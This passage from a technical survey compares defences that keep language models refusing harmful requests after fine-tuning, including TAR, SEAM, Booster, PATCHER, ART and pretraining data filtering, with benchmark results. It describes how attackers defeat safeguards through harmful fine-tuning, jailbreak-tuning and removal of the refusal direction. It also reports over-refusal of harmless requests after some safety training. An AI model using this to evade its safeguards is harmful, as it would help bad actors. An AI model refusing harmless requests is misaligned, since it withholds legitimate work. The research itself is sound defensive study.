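$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

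Here $p_0$ is the original safe model. Training raises a token's probability less strongly once the new model makes the token more likely than $p_0$ did, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes this effect weaken sooner. With a large $\beta_t$ on the first five tokens, the ASR after the same kind of attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Customers' fine-tuned models performed only slightly worse on most tasks, although accuracy on school mathematics reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This loss doesn't protect open-weight models, because attackers who have the weights can choose their own loss.

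The model augmented with safety recovery examples held up better than the original under benign training, but it was still vulnerable to hostile fine-tuning.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Customers can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

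Newer results are much more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four models on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen 3 4B had become safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average. The damage in the 2023 study may partly reflect when training stopped, since models in the newer experiments were close to their least safe after a single pass.

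Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a safety figure for a fine-tuned model means little without a measure of how well the model has learned its task. People who fine-tune models for real use pick the version that does the task best, but safety studies often choose the number of training passes and other settings arbitrarily. The excerpt from their table gives task accuracy, followed by the share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard judged unsafe. *SafeLoRA* repairs a fine-tuned model by projecting the adapter's changes onto the difference between the safety-trained and pre-trained weights.

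| Model and task | Before training | LoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science with reasoning | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B, school mathematics | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2%, 27.0% | 86.9%, 48.7% | 84.8%, 4.5% |
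| Qwen 3 8B, science with reasoning | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA's safest version for Llama reduced unsafe answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but removed most of the mathematical ability the model had gained in training. A study that reported only the safety result would have missed this loss. The most accurate version kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% unsafe answers, so much of the apparent loss came from how the version was selected.

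The 48.7% for Qwen 3 4B is also misleading because Llama Guard judged many meaningless replies unsafe. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the model to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests. The choice of test can change whether training appears to make a model safer. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

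### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

LoRA can also be used to train a model to refuse. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe answer or, for DPO, with both a safe and an unsafe answer. They either updated every weight or trained only a LoRA adapter, and some of the runs that updated every weight also included 12,000 ordinary examples. The ASR below is for WildJailbreak, which they did not use in training, and "maths" is a set of 500 competition problems.

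| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | MMLU | Maths | Qwen 2.5 7B: ASR | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Supervised, all weights | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Supervised, all weights, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
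| DPO, all weights | 6.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% | 16.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.2% | 54.4% | 46.2% | 29.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% |

Updating every weight on safety data alone gave the lowest ASR but reduced general performance the most. Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model had probably not forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often refused harmless instructions. On Llama, mixing in ordinary data restored most of the lost performance but brought back most of the jailbreaks. On Qwen, it recovered only one of the nearly 11 points lost in mathematics, and the ASR rose to 16.3%, still well below the original 40.1%. LoRA with supervised training came closest to combining a low ASR with preserved general performance, although a third model, Mistral 7B, still lost 3.4 points on MMLU.

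These attacks were static. When Chen and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection with adaptive attacks, full fine-tuning resisted them better than LoRA on three of four models. LoRA's small disadvantage in safety may therefore grow when the attacker adapts.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 14 billion weights. Safety training often makes such models worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the *safety tax*. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning, while LoRA made them similarly safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level in mathematics, science and programming. The paper includes results after every pass through the data, so readers can check whether a shorter run of full fine-tuning would avoid the loss. The tests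 covered only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

### Why low-rank updates may spare ability

A LoRA update of rank 1 has the form $\Delta W=ba^\top$, so for an input $z$ the layer computes

$$(W+ba^\top)z=Wz+b\,(a^\top z).$$

A rank-1 weight update adds a fixed vector $b$ in proportion to how far the input points along $a$. With $a=(0,1)$ and $b=(0,0.5)$, an ordinary input of $(3,0)$ produces no change, while a harmful one of $(3,4)$ adds $(0,2)$ to the output. Amplification stored in the weights is also a rank-1 update. If refusal needs only a few directions, as Arditi's work on steering and Wei and colleagues' analysis of ranks both suggest, a small update can provide it and leave most other computations unchanged.

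Full fine-tuning has no such limit. In the 14-billion-weight model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it changed most weight matrices along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. LoRA of rank 1 did as well, or nearly as well, as any higher rank, and updating only 16 middle layers was often enough. Mou and colleagues found that the update was largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights.

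Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified linear model. If $r$ is the rank of the update, $r^*$ the rank that refusal needs and $d$ the number of independent directions that the model's existing ability uses, then

$$\text{loss of ability}\;\propto\;\frac{r-r^*}{d}.$$

An update with ten more directions than it needs would do 50 times as much damage to an ability that uses 20 directions as to one that uses 1,000. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that LoRA should protect reasoning, which they take to use many directions, better than it protects simple instruction following. When they repeated the experiment on an instruction-tuned model, LoRA was no longer effective.

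Mou and colleagues got their good results with instruction-tuned models, so the two studies conflict. The studies used different safety data and tests, and neither tried the other's training method.

### An adapter that depends on the prompt

A standard adapter changes the model's treatment of every prompt, harmless or not. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a small network, the *gate*, that reads the model's activations for the prompt and sets the adapter's strength $g(x)$ between 0 and 1:

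$$h'=\big(W+g(x)\,\Delta W\big)h.$$

At $g(x)=0$ the model behaves as if it had no adapter, and at $g(x)=1$ the adapter has its full effect. The gate is trained on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. An extra loss, $\max\big(0,\,m-(g_{\text{unsafe}}-g_{\text{safe}})\big)$, pushes the gate to score the unsafe prompt in each pair at least $m$ higher than the safe one. The adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts with safe answers. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

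| | HarmBench ASR | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Released circuit-breaker model | 15.5% | 2.4% | 76.4% | 66.2% |

CLEAR preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but its MMLU score fell slightly more than with either of the two simpler methods. On Gemma 2 2B, CLEAR raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.8% to 9.6%. The always-on adapter reduced mathematical ability about as much as full fine-tuning did, which counts against the idea that LoRA protects ability regardless of the model and training data.

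Like conditional steering, CLEAR adds almost no protection to the original model when a harmful prompt gets a low gate score. The gate also runs only once, before the answer begins, so it cannot react if the answer turns harmful later. An exploratory attack that altered activations directly succeeded against CLEAR in 0% to 18.4% of cases, depending on the layer, and against ordinary LoRA in 31% to 54%. The attack requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access could set $g(x)$ to zero. It also provides little evidence about how well CLEAR resists users who search for wording that lowers the gate score.

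### New attack styles, languages and tasks

Robustness to one collection of jailbreaks may not carry over to another. The Llama model that Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained with reasoning complied with 6.7% of StrongREJECT prompts but 45.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, and the second rate was hardly better than after plain supervised training. After supervised training, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and other changes of framing, while Qwen resisted these better but was more vulnerable to encoded requests.

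Adding more attack styles to the training data seems to help against unseen attacks. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added them one group at a time. With LoRA, Llama's ASR on the unseen WildJailbreak prompts fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.16. Each round also added more examples, so the variety of attacks may not explain the whole drop in ASR.

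Jain and colleagues point out that a model may also understand requests in languages in which it never learned to refuse, because safety datasets are far smaller than pre-training data and mostly in English. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3, which had only ordinary refusal training, complied more often with translated requests than with untranslated ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only English and acknowledge that further fine-tuning might affect other languages differently.

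A model acting as an agent often begins its output with a tool call or a web action, rather than the apology or explanation a chat model would give. This makes refusals that depend on the opening words easy to lose. Hahm and colleagues' Llama agent lost such refusals when it was trained on harmless web tasks.

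## Training meant to survive fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to withstand later changes to the weights, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can be enough to undo it. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models that stay safe after further fine-tuning. Developers apply these *alignment-stage defences* before they release a model. For open-weight models, they can't add such defences later because they don't control how other people train the published weights.

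### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced *Tampering Attack Resistance* (TAR). They start with a model that already refuses harmful requests. At each training step they fine-tune a copy of it on harmful data, measure how far the copy now prefers harmful answers, and adjust the original weights so that the next copy will hold up better. If $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR solves

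$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

For refusal, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The other term protects ordinary ability. On harmless text $x$, it keeps the model's predictions accurate and its residual stream $h_\theta$ close to the values $h_0$ from before this training:

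$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_\theta(x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each of the original weights $\theta$ affects all 64 steps of the simulated attack. TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift $\delta$, computing the gradient at $\theta+\delta$ and applying it to $\theta$.

Suppose a model refuses only while two of its weights are both above zero. The weights start at $(1,1)$, and the simulated attack lowers the first by 2, so the attacked copy has $(-1,1)$ and stops refusing. Training raises the first weight to 3, after which the same attack leaves $(1,1)$ and the copy still refuses. An attack twice as long would still succeed, and so would one that lowered the second weight by 2.

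In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, TAR's benefit for refusal was small. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average ASR was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers did worse than both, at 84.8%. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

TAR looked much stronger when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to suppress dangerous knowledge. Accuracy on questions related to biological weapons averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The side effects were again large, with accuracy on other subjects falling from 67.3% to 54.7%. They also found that protection varied when the attacker used LoRA-style methods or settings that the simulated attacks had not covered.

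Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues reported that this protection was fragile in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They tested the knowledge version of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains the activations for harmful text to resemble random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed these defences could resist. Small changes, such as a different random seed or format for the test questions, could make either defence fail. The original test of RepNoise had involved no randomness, so it could show only one outcome of each attack.

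### Making the attack damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method meant to make fine-tuning on harmful data either fail or ruin the model, so that the attacker gets nothing useful.

Let $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ be the model's loss on harmful answers, which an attacker tries to reduce, and $\ell_{\text{useful}}$ its loss on ordinary ones. Their gradients are $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{useful}}$. One step of a fine-tuning attack moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{harm}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and this changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

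$$\Delta\ell_{\text{useful}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{useful}}\cdot g_{\text{harm}}.$$

The attack does no damage to ordinary ability if the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers are at right angles, but if they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. With $g_{\text{harm}}=(2,0)$, $g_{\text{useful}}=(-1,0)$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step raises the ordinary loss by 0.2.

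SEAM trains the model towards this opposition with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)+\beta\cos\big(g_{\text{harm}},g_{\text{useful}}\big).$$

The cosine term causes attacks to reduce the model's general ability. When Wang and colleagues left it out, attacks no longer had this effect. The logarithmic term makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more. The middle term trains the model to refuse and also keeps it usable. Without it, general performance fell close to guessing before any attack.

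Minimising the cosine requires second derivatives of the loss, which nobody can compute in full for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate the part they need by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $v$ a direction and $\epsilon$ a small number, then

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

On Llama 2 7B, SEAM reduced average accuracy on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 24% to 16%. The model could still be trained for ordinary tasks, although its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 17.3%, compared with 18.8% without SEAM.

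To test unfamiliar harms, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with examples from seven others. After the strongest attack, SEAM had a harmfulness score of 0% and an accuracy of 26.6% on the general tests, compared with 77.5% and 48.9% for the original model. After the weakest attack, SEAM had a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an accuracy of 49.7%. The paper counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its accuracy stays above 30%, so the weakest attack narrowly succeeded and the strongest failed.

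The collapse in general ability also depends on what else is in the attacker's data. When 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary, SEAM kept the harmfulness score to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, but general ability did not fall at all. Wang and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately try to preserve the model's ability to future work.

### Booster and related defences

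Most other alignment-stage defences are simpler. *Booster* simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the progress that the attacker would make. Leaving out some scaling, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\ell_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta-\alpha g_{\text{harm}}\big)\Big].$$

If one step would cut the attacker's loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the bracket is 0.4. Training tries to bring it towards zero.

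*Vaccine* trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs its internal activations, as fine-tuning does, and *T-Vaccine* concentrates on the layers that matter most for safety. *SDD* teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general ability. *CTRL* rewrites training answers in wording that is more predictable to the model. *RSN-Tune* trains only neurons that respond to harmful requests and are not needed for ordinary tasks.

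The ranking of defences can depend on whether researchers count refusals or rate the content of the answers. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram (2026) combined the defences Vaccine and Booster in one procedure, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data that included harmful examples. The combination got the best score from OpenAI's content moderation tool, but Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%.

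### TamperBench

Researchers had tested each defence with its own attacks and measure of harm, so the published results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to test all the defences in the same way. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with a defence built in.

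Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one optimised its input embeddings. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings. They then took the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. The embedding attack needed too much compute for such a search, so they ran it with one published configuration.

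The worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. *Jailbreak-tuning*, which trains a model to comply with requests that carry a particular jailbreak, produced the highest score on 14 of them. Plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as damaging, with an average score of 0.82 compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning.

None of the defended copies of Llama 3 held up well. The model with circuit breakers refused about as rarely after harmful fine-tuning as the undefended one. CRL, the contrastive variant, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After harmful fine-tuning, the average stayed at 0.85 and the worst case fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

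TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the largest improvement that Hossain and colleagues report for a defended copy. After the harmful attacks, the model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. Formatting explains part of that loss, since the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. Most of the loss was real, though, because a grader that accepted answers in any form raised the score only to 0.24.

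This weakness makes TAR's worst-case score harder to interpret. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model needed to score only about 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. An attacker who broke it may have ended up with a model that complied with harmful requests but answered them poorly. Ordinary users would also have had a model this weak, even without an attack.

The scorer also affects how useful TAR appears. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores. By that measure, TAR's average after harmful attacks was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger improvement than in the worst-case figures.

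Besides testing released copies, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm score after harmful attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro on the Llama models to below 0.10, yet the average harm score stayed at 0.70 or more. Some of this may reflect poor settings, since plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data damaged the model just as badly.

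### Weaker attacks and larger models

Several of these defences assume an attacker with limited means, so Hossain and colleagues tried a short, weakened LoRA attack using data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned the settings of Booster and a simplified TAR to resist it, then searched again for the attack's best settings.

After tuning, some defences helped. Booster reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen 3 8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pre-trained Llama 3 8B. The simplified TAR, which simulates one training step instead of 64, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama. Tuning also usually reduced the capability lost to the defences, although Booster still lowered the chat version's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every configuration.

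The difference matters most to companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. They can screen uploaded data and limit how long training runs, which may restrict an attacker to something like the weakened version of the attack. A developer that publishes weights cannot do either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that outside researchers have repeatedly undone post-training defences within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same review for a higher figure, several hundred steps for the best methods. Papers that introduce a defence often claim that it resists thousands of steps.

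Larger models were no harder to attack. In shorter searches of 30 trials, harmful LoRA training brought Qwen 3 32B to a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version. It brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen 3 32B to 0.88. These models had no added defence, so the experiment doesn't show whether TAR or SEAM would work better at that size.

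### Longer simulated attacks

One likely reason for TAR's weakness is that its simulated attacks are too short. TAR simulates a fresh attack for every training step, so longer ones quickly become unaffordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total shift in the weights $\delta$, and reuses it for many training steps. With $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ as the loss on safe answers, PATCHER minimises

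$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The recorded shift becomes less accurate as $\theta$ changes, but the paper's analysis shows that the error grows slowly when training steps are small. After some time, PATCHER runs a new attack and replaces $\delta$.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after an attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, on one of three harmful datasets.

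| Training before the attack | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did best throughout, but its advantage depended heavily on the attacker's data. The paper's abstract reports that PATCHER reduced the attack success rate by 67.5% relative to the next best method, but this is the result for dataset A. The same calculation gives 6% for dataset C.

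In PATCHER's experiments, TAR did worse than plain safety training on every dataset. PATCHER proposes a competing method and tested TAR on a much smaller model than the original TAR paper used, so poor settings could explain part of this result. But TAR also failed to help on two of the three models in TamperBench's experiments.

### Removing refusal without fine-tuning

These defences are all meant to withstand fine-tuning, but someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) by removing the refusal direction from protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate (ASR) below is for BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions.

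| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

SEAM gave little protection, and the model complied with most of the harmful requests. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, so it did not collapse. TAR protected better, but the model trained with it had already lost about 20 points on MMLU before the edit.

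The ASR figures after the edit count a request as broken if any of 96 edited versions of the model complied. When Kuo and colleagues used only one version, selected in advance on separate requests, the ASR was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. They also trained both defences themselves, and their version of TAR used simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so the original TAR recipe might give different results.

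### Protection against one kind of change

The edit could succeed because of how both defences work mathematically. TAR lowers the average harm over the attacks it simulates, but its loss does not limit what the model does at other weight settings. In the earlier example, training raised the first weight to 3 because the simulated attack lowered it. An edit that subtracts 2 from the second weight gives $(3,-1)$, and the model stops refusing.

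SEAM's trap has a similar gap. For any small weight change $\Delta$, the loss on ordinary answers changes by about $g_{\text{useful}}\cdot\Delta$. SEAM makes this change positive when $\Delta$ follows the gradient of harmful training, but removing the refusal direction changes the weights without following that gradient. With $g_{\text{useful}}=(-1,0)$ as before, a weight change of $(0,-3)$ leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, however much it affects refusal.

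Some protection against one kind of weight change may still carry over to another if both affect the same weights in similar ways. TAR's lower ASR in Kuo and colleagues' test suggests that this can happen, but developers cannot assume it will without testing. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. One common rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts. They recommend that claims about a model's durability be equally precise about the kinds of weight change they cover.

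Even a complete list of weight changes would omit attacks that leave the weights alone. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to alter its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded jailbreak prompts from TAR's threat model.

An obvious remedy is to include more kinds of attack in the training. Kuo and colleagues did this with *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), which simulates the removal of the refusal direction and trains the model to avoid harmful answers afterwards. With $\tilde\theta$ as the edited weights, its loss is

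$$\mathcal{L}=-\gamma_1\log\ell_{\text{harm}}(\tilde\theta)+\gamma_2\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta).$$

On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the ASR after the edit from 93% to 49% when applied to the original model, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Kuo and colleagues also compared the edit with an ordinary fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a different judge and different BeaverTails questions for this comparison, and the rates were much higher than in their main test.

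| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and SEAM gave almost none against the edit. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both, but each attack still succeeded on more than 40% of requests. TAR's ASR after the edit was 26% in the main test but 83% here, so any single estimate of its robustness is uncertain.

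ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% in the original Gemma model but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% in the TAR version. Kuo and colleagues think defences of this kind will remain vulnerable as long as they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them, which a model learns in pretraining.

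## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data

Refusal training, steering and circuit breakers all try to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it already has. With *pretraining data filtering*, developers instead remove dangerous material from the text before the model learns from it. An attacker only has to make a model reveal knowledge it has, but must find and supply any knowledge the model never learned.

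### The filter in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material.

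The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for keywords that a language model picked out from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the web documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and pass without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which separates documents about the unwanted subject from those that only use some of its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

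The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The "weak" version filters the web text the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

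To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they made two harder versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

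The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the first version, but circuit breakers lowered scores more than filtering did. On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. Filtering did not appear to reduce overall performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the sensitive biology documents. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which they report is more than ten times what post-training defences had withstood. They compared filtering directly with circuit breakers and with a version of circuit breakers that adds adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and had done poorly in earlier tests.

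The two approaches differed even more clearly after ordinary fine-tuning. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working after training on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology did not change. We would expect this if the filtered models lack the knowledge, because general articles can disrupt a mechanism that suppresses knowledge but contain little of the knowledge itself.

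The test favoured the filter in one respect, because the keywords came from the same collection of documents that the attacker later used. The developers had therefore anticipated the attacker's subject almost exactly, whereas a real developer would have to guess it.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breakers resisted answering even with the abstract, because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of harmful text wherever it comes from.

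The two methods therefore work well together. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on its activations. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant passage in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search engine could read it without the model. The model adds more if it can combine passages or explain them to someone who would not otherwise understand them. The multiple-choice test does not measure either ability.

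They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge, by adding documents in which another model had rewritten the biology incorrectly. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They think this is because even wrong text about biology can help a model guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Why unlearning comes undone

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. A common method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads about the unwanted subject. If $h$ is an activation in the original model, $h'$ the same activation in the new one, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a number that sets the length, the loss is

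$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h'-cu\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h'-h\rVert^2.$$

The second term limits changes to the model's activations on other text, much like the retain loss in circuit breakers. Unlike circuit breakers, RMU pushes the unwanted activations toward a fixed target.

Further training often reverses unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on sensitive questions after modest retraining. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

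*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one of two unlearned subjects, biology and hacking, also brought back knowledge of the other. Biology texts don't teach hacking, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that testing a model's answers is not enough to tell whether it has forgotten something. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until their predictions matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only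 model.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Judging by the third model, developers could keep hidden knowledge out of a new model by applying unlearning to the old one before *distillation*, which means training the new model to imitate the old one. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. After unlearning, the new model learns only what the old one still shows in its predictions, which doesn't include the hidden knowledge.

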